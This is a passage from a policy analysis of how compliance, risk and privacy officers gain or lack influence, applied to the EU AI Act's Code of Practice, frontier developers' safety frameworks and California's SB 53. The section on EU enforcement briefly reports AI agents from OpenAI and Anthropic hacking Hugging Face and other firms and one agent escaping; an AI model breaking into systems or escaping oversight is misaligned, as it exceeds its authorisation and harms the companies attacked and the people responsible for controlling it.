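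None of these rules gives the accountable person a veto over the risk or a guaranteed budget, which is the basis of the argument against them. The PRA describes a hypothetical business unit that repeatedly breaches its risk limits and then loses so much that the bank falls short of its capital requirements. In that case, the PRA might consider sanctions against both the head of the unit and the chief risk officer (CRO). The CRO could therefore have to answer for trades that only the head of the unit could stop.

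The CRO's best protection might then be to put many warnings in writing. A written warning is useful if it persuades someone to act, but it may also satisfy the test of reasonable steps when nobody does and the bank keeps making the same dangerous trades.

Responses to HM Treasury's consultation give some support to these worries, although firms that want lighter rules have a reason to complain about the current ones. Some respondents warned that cutting too many senior roles could leave gaps or put too much responsibility on the people who remained. Several firms said that the UK's accountability rules deterred foreign candidates, particularly Americans. This may be because the jobs don't reliably come with enough control to manage the risk, or because candidates dislike being liable at all. Several respondents also described the annual certificate for less senior staff as a formality.

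None of this evidence is strong. A better test would compare the budgets, staff and vetoes of risk or security officers before and after a law made them liable, but nobody seems to have done one. Until someone does, the safest assumption is that liability works best on people who already have power. A chief executive who fears a *Park* prosecution can order the warehouse cleaned immediately, while a CISO with the same fear may have to persuade the CFO first. The CISO has much more leverage if the company would struggle to replace them.

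## How firms carry out a mandate, and why the same office is strong in one and weak in another

Two companies can appoint the same kind of officer under the same law, yet one officer stops bad projects while the other mostly writes reports. Part of the difference comes from how each company carries out the law.

Suppose a statute requires companies that sell phone apps to take "reasonable" care of customers' data and to appoint a privacy officer. A product manager wants an app to record its users' location every minute. The statute does not mention location, so someone at the company has to decide whether recording it this way is reasonable.

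### From a vague rule to an ordinary decision

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, developed an influential account of how companies make such decisions, first in a 1992 article on civil rights law and later in the book *Working Law* (2016). Applied roughly to the app company, her account begins with the lawyers and compliance staff, who are the first to interpret "reasonable" and tend to treat the law as a risk of being sued. They copy what similar companies have done: a privacy policy, annual training, and a form that the privacy officer signs for each new product. The product manager fills in the form and the officer signs it. The form has no question about whether the company needs to know where its customers are, so the app goes on sale without anyone having considered it.

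If a customer sues, the company can produce the policy, the training records and the signed form. A judge who has seen much the same at other respectable companies may accept them as reasonable care without asking what they achieved. When that happens, companies have largely written the standard that judges apply to them. Edelman calls this "legal endogeneity" because part of the law's content comes from the organisations it is supposed to govern.

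American law on sexual harassment followed a similar course, adopting within 18 years a precaution that personnel specialists had recommended. *The Strength of a Weak State* (Dobbin and Sutton, 1998) describes how federal guidelines in 1980 declared harassment a form of illegal sex discrimination but did not explain how employers should prevent it. Management journals filled the gap by advising employers to train supervisors and set up grievance procedures. According to *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020), the Supreme Court refused in 1986 to treat merely having a grievance procedure as a defence, but suggested that a better one might protect an employer. In 1998 it created a formal defence for employers that had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, if the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedures available.

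Edelman and co-authors tested parts of the theory. *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990) traced personnel practices in 52 organisations and found that the civil rights laws of the 1960s had made arbitrary treatment of employees look illegitimate. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) found that organisations began treating grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies as signs of compliance before the courts did. In federal discrimination cases from the first 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on such structures without examining them. The pattern was strongest in opinions by liberal judges, so general sympathy for employers probably does not explain it.

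A more innocent explanation may be that judges don't look closely at an employer's procedures when the rest of the employee's case is weak. Some procedures also help employees. Waldman accepts that a written policy can be a genuine first step, but notes that a company might leave it unenforced, give its diversity officer no power, or hold hearings that reject every complaint.

Companies invented the post of diversity officer, which the Civil Rights Act did not require. Under a mandate such as Regulation YY, a bank must have a chief risk officer (CRO) and cannot substitute a training course. But the bank still has to interpret what it means for the CRO to oversee risk limits, and it can copy a weak version of the job from its peers. The mandate may even make outsiders more willing to accept that weak version, because appointing a CRO meets part of the rule.

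The law professor Kimberly Krawiec, commenting on *Working Law*, identifies three conditions that contribute to symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and intermediaries who interpret the law for the company. She thinks all three are especially relevant to financial regulation. They are less of a problem in drug manufacturing, where a tablet either meets its written specification or does not.

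### Offices that outlasted the enforcement behind them

Dobbin and Sutton studied what happened when the American government expanded the rules on discrimination, workplace safety and pensions in the early 1970s. None of the new laws required employers to create departments, but many did. In their sample of 279 employers, the share with a personnel office doubled to 70% between the mid-1960s and the mid-1980s. The share with a health and safety office doubled to over 30%, and 40% acquired an office or officer for equal employment.

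Dobbin and Sutton attribute this growth largely to the laws' vagueness. Employers did not know what would count as compliance, so they hired specialists to work it out. Those specialists exaggerated the danger of lawsuits to win resources, and in 1974 the *Harvard Business Review* published "Make Your Equal Opportunity Program Court-Proof". France, by contrast, told employers to set aside 3% of jobs for disabled people, which left specialists much less to interpret.

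To check whether these departments had multiplied simply because organisations were becoming more bureaucratic, Dobbin and Sutton looked at labour relations offices, which dealt with unions and had no major new law behind them. These offices did not become more common overall, although they spread among public and nonprofit employers, where unions were growing. Health and safety offices fit the theory less well. Congress passed the main safety law in 1970, but the rate at which employers created these offices did not clearly rise until after 1980.

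By then the Reagan administration was cutting enforcement, and it halved the staff of the agency that oversaw affirmative action by federal contractors. Employers kept creating the new offices. Personnel managers had begun to argue that the offices were good for business because diversity would bring new ideas and safety programmes would make workers more loyal. Some of these claims had evidence. Managers at one textile company automated production to comply with limits on cotton dust, and then documented gains in productivity.

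An office is more likely to survive a change of government if executives think it is profitable. But its head may then find it harder to argue for a decision that costs money. Dobbin and Sutton cite evidence that some employers cut affirmative action programmes and raided pension funds after enforcement weakened, even as the offices continued to spread. Regulators who judged employers by counting offices would therefore have overestimated how much they were doing.

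The figures are a little uncertain. The researchers collected them retrospectively, going back to 1955, and only 45% of the employers they approached gave usable answers. Employers with personnel offices were probably more likely to reply.

### Why researchers obeyed one safety team and went over the other's head

These studies explain why companies create offices and why many are weak. Huising's study of the university's health physicists and biosafety officers is more useful for explaining why two offices with the same authority can differ in influence. All seven complaints Huising recorded about the health physicists' rules and advice stayed within the laboratories, while 11 of the 13 about the biosafety officers reached managers.

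One complaint was about having to keep laboratory doors shut when certain materials were present, which both groups required. One researcher estimated that this would mean getting up about 40 times a day. When a health physicist found a door open, he listened to the complaints, sympathised, and insisted that the researchers close it. He checked again over the next two days.

The biosafety officers raised the matter at their annual inspections but did not hear how much people hated the rule. Eventually the departments' safety coordinators asked which regulation required it. The officers admitted that none did and that they had relied on their professional judgment, so the university dropped their version of the rule.

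The health physicists also helped researchers. They cleaned up small spills that researchers were supposed to handle, and once lent their laboratory to a professor who had lost space during a renovation. When one of them found a contaminated needle in the wrong bin, he arranged new training for the laboratory without reporting anyone. The managers later moved the disposal of biological needles and broken glass from the biosafety officers to the health physicists, who received extra staff and money in return.

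A legislature can give a compliance officer regular access to the places where people do the work, though it cannot make those people like the officer. If a mandate requires only an annual review, the officer may be as poorly informed as the biosafety officers were. Legislators should also write the most important requirements into the law, since the biosafety officers' door rule did not last once people learned that it was based only on professional judgment.

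Close contact may also make an officer who depends on goodwill too lenient, and private corrections can hide a pattern of mistakes. One health physicist told Huising that when you fix a problem in the laboratory, "there is no record" and nobody outside knows about it. That was good for the group's reputation but would make it hard for an inspector to assess its work.

The university was also unusual in some ways. The complaints became dangerous to the biosafety officers only after it appointed managers people could complain to. The researchers had higher status than the safety staff, so expertise and formal authority were probably not enough to make the researchers cooperate. Huising notes that expertise alone may be enough where the people being supervised have less power. A privacy officer dealing with a company's most valued engineers is probably in a position more like that of the university's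 safety staff.

### Risk managers and the tools they make

Officers can also gain influence by producing something that decision makers want to use. *How do risk managers become influential?* (Hall, Mikes and Millo, 2015) follows risk managers at two UK banks over five years. It examines how they built personal connections with decision makers and how they adopted tools and reshaped them for use in the bank, which the paper calls "toolmaking".

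A risk manager might send the head of trading a long monthly report that nobody reads. A better tool would show how much each planned bond purchase could lose if interest rates rose. If the head of trading starts checking it before buying, the risk manager affects the decision without having a veto. Hall and colleagues argue that earlier accounting research concentrated on formal structure and personal connections and paid too little attention to tools.

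Two banks are too few to show how common this is, but the study suggests one reason why requiring banks to have chief risk officers (CROs) made no detectable difference to their overall risk. Two CROs with identical reporting lines could have very different tools and relationships. Even an influential CRO may not restrain risk, because traders may be keenest on a tool that helps them find room for more of it.

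### Does vague law help privacy officers?

On Edelman's account, vague law tends to produce weak offices because it lets companies define compliance for themselves. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan view vague law much more favourably in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), which draws on almost one hundred interviews with corporate privacy officers, regulators and other specialists in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom.

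Privacy officers had the most power in Germany and the United States, where companies also had the strongest privacy practices. The two countries regulate privacy very differently, but both had relatively open-ended rules. In France and Spain, the rules were more detailed, and companies tended to develop compliance procedures that were less integrated into their work.

Bamberger and Mulligan argue that open-ended law strengthens privacy officers when regulators are active. Suppose a company plans an app that tracks people every minute. If a detailed rule lists what the company must do, the privacy officer may only need to check the list. If the law instead requires reasonable care and the regulator brings cases, the officer may be the person best able to judge how the regulator would react to the tracking. The product manager then has a good reason to ask the officer before building the app.

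Law professor Ari Waldman reached a bleaker conclusion. Waldman's 2020 article draws on interviews with engineers, privacy staff and companies that sell compliance software. For *Industry Unbound* (2021), Waldman spent time inside three unnamed companies and attended their meetings, according to ZDNET.

Waldman found that privacy officers might see privacy as a matter of customers' trust, while many engineers thought about the choices an app offers its users. Engineers often made privacy decisions case by case and put speed first. The engineers in the app company might therefore add a button asking users to agree to location tracking and assume that nothing more was needed.

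Waldman argues in the chapter *Privacy's Discourses* that companies teach their staff such narrow definitions of privacy that even employees who see themselves as its advocates end up supporting products built on collecting data. A privacy officer might, for example, work hard to improve the consent button without questioning why the app needs the data. Waldman does not think greed alone can explain this pattern, since technology companies also employ many people to protect privacy.

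The two accounts disagree about vague law. Bamberger and Mulligan think it gives capable officers room to build something better than a checklist, whereas Waldman thinks it lets companies define their duties narrowly. Their views on detailed rules are closer. Waldman complains that rules about procedure can produce paper trails instead of privacy, and Bamberger and Mulligan reported much the same from France and Spain.

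Some of the remaining disagreement between Waldman and Bamberger and Mulligan comes from whom they studied. For their earlier American research, *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed privacy officers whom their peers had identified as industry leaders. These officers could show what a strong officer can do, but they were unlikely to be typical. Waldman paid more attention to product design, where engineers can ignore even an officer who has a lot of influence with the chief executive. But Bamberger and Mulligan told Solove that they had also interviewed engineers at the companies in their later study. Waldman's three companies may not be typical either.

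Bamberger and Mulligan have better evidence on what gives an officer standing among executives, while Waldman has better evidence on whether that standing affects the product. An active regulator may get the officer into the executives' meetings, but to influence the product the officer probably also needs regular contact with engineers, as the health physicists had with researchers. A stronger test would compare how much data similar products collected at companies with strong and weak officers.

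The campaign group noyb surveyed more than 1,000 data protection officers, whom EU law requires many organisations to appoint. According to the compliance company Osano, 70% thought authorities needed to issue clear decisions and enforce the law. This gives some support to the case for active regulators and suggests that many officers want less ambiguity. However, Osano warns that noyb is not neutral, and people who answer a campaign group's survey may be unusually worried about compliance.

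### How to tell a working mandate from a symbolic one

An inspector visiting the app company would want to know whether the privacy officer changes what the company builds. The most direct evidence is a record of disagreements, including projects the officer refused or altered and cases where an executive overruled the officer. If the officer has signed 400 forms without objecting to anything, the inspector should ask why.

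An officer who works like the health physicists may settle most problems before anyone writes them down, so a thin file does not prove symbolic compliance. The inspector can compare the first design of the app with the version on sale and ask the engineers what changed. If they cut location tracking from once a minute to once a day after talking to the officer, the mandate is having some effect even without a formal refusal.

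The budget shows how much work the officer can do. Dobbin and Sutton report Edelman's finding that affirmative action offices averaged fewer than two employees in companies and more than seven in public agencies. Two people may be enough in a small company, so the inspector should compare the number of staff with the number of products they review. The officer may also have other duties. In IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report*, a survey by a professional association, 69% of chief privacy officers had taken on additional responsibilities. This may mean that executives trust them more, but it may also leave them less time for privacy.

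The officer also needs access to information that the product department has not selected. The biosafety officers learned about laboratories mainly from written research plans and published papers, so they missed much of what happened there. The altered test results at Intas could have misled even an honest reviewer. The app company's officer should be able to see what data the app collects without relying on the product manager's description. The inspector can also check how long before launch the officer first heard about the project.

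Finally, the inspector should find out who can dismiss the officer, cut their pay or move them to another job. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids organisations from dismissing or penalising their data protection officers for doing the job, but an employer may claim another reason. The inspector should therefore also ask how previous officers left, and whether any had objected to a product shortly before leaving.

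## The EU code of practice: four risk responsibilities for frontier AI developers

The European Union regulates frontier developers through a binding law and a voluntary code. The AI Act of 2024 requires them to assess and reduce the risks of their most capable models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission released on 10 July 2025, describes one way to do that. The Act sets few rules for a developer's internal organisation, while the code sets out which executives, directors and auditors should be responsible for risk.

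### What the Act requires and what the code adds

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that their unusual capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic computer calculations. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the relevant part of the code, includes a statement from the independent experts who led the drafting. They had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these duties, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

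The Georgetown research centre CSET (2025) lists the four duties in Article 55(1) of the Act. Developers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. None of these duties specifies who in the company does the work, so a head of product could run every safety test without obviously breaching a duty.

The code's safety and security chapter is much more specific. The code has 28 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, although not all of them train models large enough for the safety chapter to apply to them. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but it must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

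Sources disagree about how much legal protection a signatory gets. CSET says the code offers a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators will assume that a company that follows the code also complies with the Act. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reads the Act more narrowly. Article 55(2) lets developers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, but the presumption in Article 40 covers only harmonised standards, the official technical standards that the EU publishes in its *Official Journal*. The narrower reading seems to fit the Act better. A developer that follows the code has a good argument that it complies, but the Commission can still disagree.

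### Enforcement so far

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

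The AI Office, part of the Commission, does this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The experts who led the drafting had wanted 100 people in the office's AI safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

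By then the Commission had a particular reason to ask, because in July an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic also broke into three other firms. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office was investigating both companies by October, but that lawyers disputed how far the Act reaches.

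In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, according to a spokesperson's account in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal probes that month.

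These questions are about incidents and practices, not job titles, but they could still bring up the code's rules on responsibility. A company explaining how an agent escaped may have to explain who was supposed to be watching it.

### Four responsibilities and who should hold them

Commitment 8 contains the code's rules on internal roles, divided into three measures. Measure 8.1 requires a signatory to define clear responsibilities for managing systemic risk "across all levels of the organisation". It names four responsibilities and describes an arrangement that would satisfy the measure.

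| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it in the code's arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or an independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research or head of product |
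| Support and monitoring | Helping with and checking the company's risk management | At least one executive who does not run that work, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Telling the board, or another independent body, whether risk management is adequate | A chief audit executive, head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate |

The last three rows correspond to the three lines model, with the board above them. The code uses "ownership" in the same narrow sense as that model, so the research and product teams own the risk, not the safety team.

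The code gives ownership of risk to executives such as the heads of research and product, rather than to a safety team. The head of research chooses what to train and how, and the head of product chooses who gets access and with what restrictions. If the safety team owned the risk, these executives could treat danger as somebody else's problem. Under the code, they should pass specific responsibilities to the managers below them, such as whoever runs a particular product.

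In the earlier example, a developer's head of product wants to release a model on Thursday, while the head of testing wants another month to explain some odd results. Under the code, the head of product can fairly claim to own the risk, but this does not settle the argument, because owning a risk in the code's sense does not include the right to accept it on the company's behalf.

The executive responsible for monitoring "must not also be responsible" for core business activities that may create systemic risk. A head of research therefore cannot hold the role, and the chief executive probably cannot either, since a chief executive is ultimately responsible for research and products. The monitoring executive should be a member of senior management, which rules out a junior manager without authority.

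This gives the monitor only limited protection. The code requires assurance to reach the board but, unlike Regulation YY, does not specifically require the monitoring executive to report to the board. Commitment 8 also does not specify who appoints or can dismiss that executive, or how quickly the company must fill the post if they leave.

Ownership and monitoring also overlap awkwardly. Measure 8.1 defines ownership to include managing the processes by which the company assesses risk, but in the arrangement it describes, the monitoring executive's job includes "conducting risk assessments". Suppose the head of testing wants to add a week of tests for hacking ability. The head of product could cite Measure 8.1 to object that managing the assessment process is part of ownership, and the head of testing could cite it to reply that conducting assessments is part of monitoring.

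The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examines how to interpret Commitment 8, focusing on Measure 8.1 because "the need for clarification is greatest here". It analyses the measures' wording, context and purpose, compares them with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives developers a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. The checklist could help a developer resolve the overlap before a dispute begins, but it does not change the text that the companies signed.

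### How firm the arrangement is

A signatory must define the four responsibilities clearly, but it can allocate them "as suitable" for its structure and complexity, so this arrangement is optional. If it follows all four parts, as appropriate for the risks of its models, the code presumes that it has fulfilled Measure 8.1. This is a safe harbour, an optional way to comply that lets a company avoid an argument with the regulator.

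A developer that makes its head of safety the owner of systemic risk and leaves out the head of research loses the presumption, because the code's arrangement gives ownership to executives who run the risky work. It might still satisfy the measure if it could persuade the AI Office that its responsibilities were clear and suited the company. But a developer with no clear owner would have broken its commitment, however unusual its structure was.

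Even then, the company would have broken a voluntary promise, which is not automatically a breach of the Act. To impose a fine, the Commission would presumably have to link the confusion over responsibility to one of the Act's legal duties, for instance by showing that nobody had properly assessed a risk because nobody knew whose job it was. The company would pay the fine. Commitment 8 does not make a head of research personally liable the way the UK's Senior Managers Regime makes bankers liable.

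The rules are looser for small and medium-sized companies. One director can take charge of oversight instead of a committee. A small company still needs an executive to monitor risk, but the code does not repeat the requirement that this person stay out of research and product development. The board can provide assurance by periodically reviewing the company's risk management. This is reasonable for a company with thirty employees, but a small developer can train a dangerous model, and the founder who designed it may also be the person who checks whether it is safe.

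Internal audit is also somewhat optional. Measure 8.1 lists internal and external assurance providers among the levels of an organisation only "if available", although someone must provide assurance. Under the code's arrangement, a larger company should have an internal audit function or an equivalent. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that such a function would help developers carry out Commitment 8. Internal auditors could examine individual models, the systems built around them and the company's governance, and keep doing so as the technology changes.

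An outside evaluator who tests one model before its release is unlikely to find out that the company ignored its own procedures for the previous two models. An internal auditor could find this out, but would need enough technical knowledge to challenge the testing team. According to the paper, the division of work between internal audit, outside evaluators, safety teams and the board still needs clarifying.

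### Whether outsiders can see who is responsible

Each signatory must adopt a Safety and Security Framework, a document that explains how the company manages systemic risk. The framework must describe how the company has allocated responsibility under Commitment 8. The company gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework.

This resembles the responsibilities map that the Prudential Regulation Authority requires of British banks, but it is less demanding. The code calls only for a description, and the AI Office would learn very little from a framework that assigns ownership to "senior leadership".

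The company must also review its framework at least once a year after it releases a model. The review covers any times the company failed to follow the framework, and why. The company must also keep track of the "key decisions" in its risk management and show them to the AI Office on request. If someone overruled the testing team, for example, an official could ask who it was, and the company should be able to answer.

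The public will usually learn less, because a signatory has to publish only a summary of its framework, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. In 2025, CSET criticised this limit for reducing outside scrutiny. The AI Office also has to take much of what it receives on trust. In an open letter that Uuk describes, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argued that the most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

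### Staff, money, information and computing power

The people who hold the four responsibilities need resources to carry them out, so Measure 8.2 requires management bodies to oversee how the company allocates those resources. They must be appropriate for the risks and include staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power.

Computing power belongs on the list because thorough tests of a large model can take a lot of it. The research department wants the same chips to train the next model, and the product department wants them to serve customers. A head of testing who has to borrow chips from the head of research might get them only at weekends. The altered test results at the Intas drug plant showed that access to information is just as important.

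The code's measure on resources does not set a minimum budget. The company's own management body decides what is "appropriate", and the code defines that body to include the executives who run the company day to day as well as the directors who supervise them. A chief executive who wants to release a model soon could refuse a request for another month of computing time and then record that the allocation was appropriate.

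The AI Office has one way to check what resources a signatory gave its internal testing team. Before releasing a model, the signatory must write a Safety and Security Model Report that describes the team's access and other resources. If the team had four days and a small share of the company's chips, the report should show it. Officials could then compare this with what other developers gave their teams.

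### A healthy risk culture

Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture" and to ensure that the people responsible for systemic risk take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to it. This wording is vague, but the measure gives examples of what a healthy culture looks like. Leaders explain the framework to staff. Employees can challenge decisions about risk, say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and use the internal reporting channels. The company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year and does not retaliate against anyone who reports a systemic risk to the authorities.

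One example that bears directly on disputes is giving staff who assess risk incentives and "sufficient independence" to discourage the company from taking too much risk. Paying testers a bonus for every model released on time would encourage it. But this is only an example of an indicator, so a signatory could omit it and still argue that its culture was healthy. The measure also does not require job security for the head of testing.

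An inspector would find some of these indicators more useful than others. A survey in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns could reflect a good culture, or it could mean the people with concerns have already left. A record of what happened after somebody raised a concern is harder to fake. Since August 2026, employees have also been able to bypass their managers by using the AI Office's whistleblower tool, as Mätzler notes. For example, an engineer who believes the company hid a failing test can tell the regulator directly.

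### Who decides whether to proceed

Commitment 8 assigns responsibility for managing, checking and overseeing risk, but not for deciding whether to release a model. Commitment 4 covers that decision in two steps.

First, the company decides in advance what risk it will accept. For each systemic risk, it normally sets tiers, which are measurable levels of ability that a model might reach. One tier might be the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The company explains in its framework how it will use the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable. It must include a safety margin that accounts for weaknesses in the tests, such as the chance that testers missed some of the model's abilities.

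The company then applies these criteria to the model. Under Measure 4.2, signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If they have not, they must reduce the risks and assess the model again. They may have to restrict the model, delay it or withdraw it from the market.

Setting risk criteria in advance is in some ways like writing the specification for a drug. CSET points out that a developer that does this cannot simply adjust its tolerance for risk when a release is near. The head of testing does not have to argue from scratch about how much risk is acceptable. The comparison is limited because tests of a model's abilities leave much more room for interpretation than measurements of the dose in a tablet. A developer can also rewrite its framework, although it must record what it changed and why,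 and send the new version to the AI Office.

Measure 4.2 also has a useful default: the company may not proceed unless someone has determined that the risks are acceptable. Silicon Valley Bank had no comparable rule. On paper, if a disagreement is still unresolved on Wednesday night, the company may not release the model on Thursday.

Neither Measure 4.1 nor Measure 4.2 specifies who within the company makes the determination, because the duty falls on "Signatories", which are the companies themselves. The chief executive, a committee or the head of product could make it. The code does not give the monitoring executive a veto or require the company to obtain that executive's agreement. If the odd test results leave room for doubt, the head of testing can argue that the safety margin is too thin, and the chief executive can still conclude that it is wide enough and release the model.

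A drug maker's chief executive could not lawfully overrule the quality unit in this way. The EU code is closer to Regulation YY, which does not give a bank's chief risk officer a veto either. The code goes further than Regulation YY in one respect, because the company must not proceed until it has judged the risk acceptable.

A developer can add its own veto by stating in its framework that it will release no model without the chief risk officer's signature. It would then have committed itself to follow that procedure, and if it later removed the veto, it would have to explain the change in the framework's changelog. This would be some protection, though far weaker than a statutory right.

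The code also requires the company to explain its decision in a model report to the AI Office. The report must justify the company's view that the risks are acceptable and describe how it decided to proceed, including whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision. A chief executive who overruled the head of testing would have to leave this out or explain it, and the prospect of having to explain it may be the head of testing's best argument for delay.

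The timing weakens that argument slightly. A company doesn't have to give the AI Office the report until the model goes on the market. If it is acting in good faith, it can send the full version up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. Officials may therefore not learn about a disputed decision until the day customers start using the model.

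### How developers have filled the roles

Several developers had safety frameworks before the code existed, with their own titles and committees. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that in July 2026, just before enforcement began, OpenAI outlined how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the code. Existing jobs do not always fit easily into the code's four roles, as the frameworks from 2025 show. Developers revise these frameworks often, so some of the arrangements may have changed since.

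OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 came fairly close to the code on oversight and monitoring. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviewed the evidence about a model and recommended safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designated, finally decided whether to release it, so the group could object to a release but not stop it. A safety committee of the board oversaw the process. The code also calls for a particular executive to be responsible for monitoring, and a group does not obviously meet that requirement unless one of its members holds the responsibility.

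Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release. If both had to agree, the officer could block a release, which is more power than the code requires. But Anthropic had given the post to its chief science officer in October 2024. If that job includes running research, the appointment does not fit the code, under which the monitoring executive must not be responsible for research. A scientist who helped to build the models may understand their dangers better than anyone else in the company, but also has more reason to want them released.

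Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 left approval to committees. When a model reached a level of ability that called for a response, the response plan would go to bodies "such as" the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" a Google compliance council. The framework did not specify which council had the final say, which a head of testing with an objection would have needed to know.

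Ownership and assurance were harder to find than monitoring in all three documents. They described who would assess a model and who would approve its release, but they did not clearly make the head of research or product responsible for systemic risk, and they did not assign assurance to a head of internal audit. Anthropic planned for an outside party to check about once a year whether it was following its main procedures, which covers part of assurance.

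*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) offers a more systematic way to look for such gaps. Its criteria include whether a developer has an executive risk officer with sufficient resources, an internal audit function involved in AI governance, a board committee that oversees decisions about risk, and a strong risk culture. These criteria overlap heavily with Commitment 8. But the paper scores what the frameworks contain, so a developer can get credit for describing a risk officer even if its head of product ignores that officer. To check whether the officer is being ignored, the AI Office would have to compare the officer's recommendations with the models the company released.

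## American frontier AI laws and bills: the developer describes its own governance

The EU's code describes four roles and the kinds of executive who should hold them, but American state laws for frontier developers leave those choices to the company. They require a large developer to publish and follow a document explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, including how it governs itself. The company can decide whether that document gives its head of testing a veto.

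California passed the first of these laws in September 2025. New York signed a stricter one three months later, then replaced most of it with California's approach. Illinois has since enacted its own law, and a bill in the US House of Representatives would add outside auditors and federal rules.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computer operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million, including affiliated companies' revenues.

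A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, most of which concern testing, security and emergencies. Two relate to who makes decisions. One is how the company reviews its test results and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The other is how it goes about "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes".

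SB 53 does not define "internal governance practices" or mention a risk officer, a board committee or internal audit. A developer could adopt the full three lines model or let its founder decide everything, and either would count as a governance practice it could describe.

There is a reasonable case for this flexibility. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which companies design their own practices, because they have much of the expertise, and the government checks their claims.

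This argument is stronger for tests than for job titles. Required tests for dangerous abilities might be out of date within a year, but a rule about who can stop a release could last longer. The FDA's rule on quality units dates from 1978, and drug manufacturing has changed a lot since. A better reason for caution is that nobody yet knows which internal arrangement works best for AI, so a legislature that picked one now might pick badly.

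According to Ziosi, California still has to choose how detailed frameworks should be. The state has few formal ways to require detail. SB 53 gives no agency general power to write rules about frameworks. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports from developers, can make rules only about accepting federal incident reports in place of state ones. The attorney general could sue a company, but would have to persuade a court that its framework has too little detail to comply.

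### An anonymous route to the directors

SB 53 has firmer requirements for informing a company's leaders of problems. A large developer must give certain employees a way to report anonymously that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law.

Suppose a tester believes that Thursday's model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and that managers have dismissed the test results. The tester can report this anonymously. The company must then update the tester every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

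The head of product therefore cannot lawfully keep the report from the board permanently. SB 53's reporting process resembles the complaints procedure that Sarbanes-Oxley requires audit committees to have, but SB 53 does not put a particular committee in charge or require the directors to do anything after reading the report. Updates to the board can also be a quarter apart, so if the tester files the report in early January, the directors might first see it in late March, after customers have been using the model for weeks.

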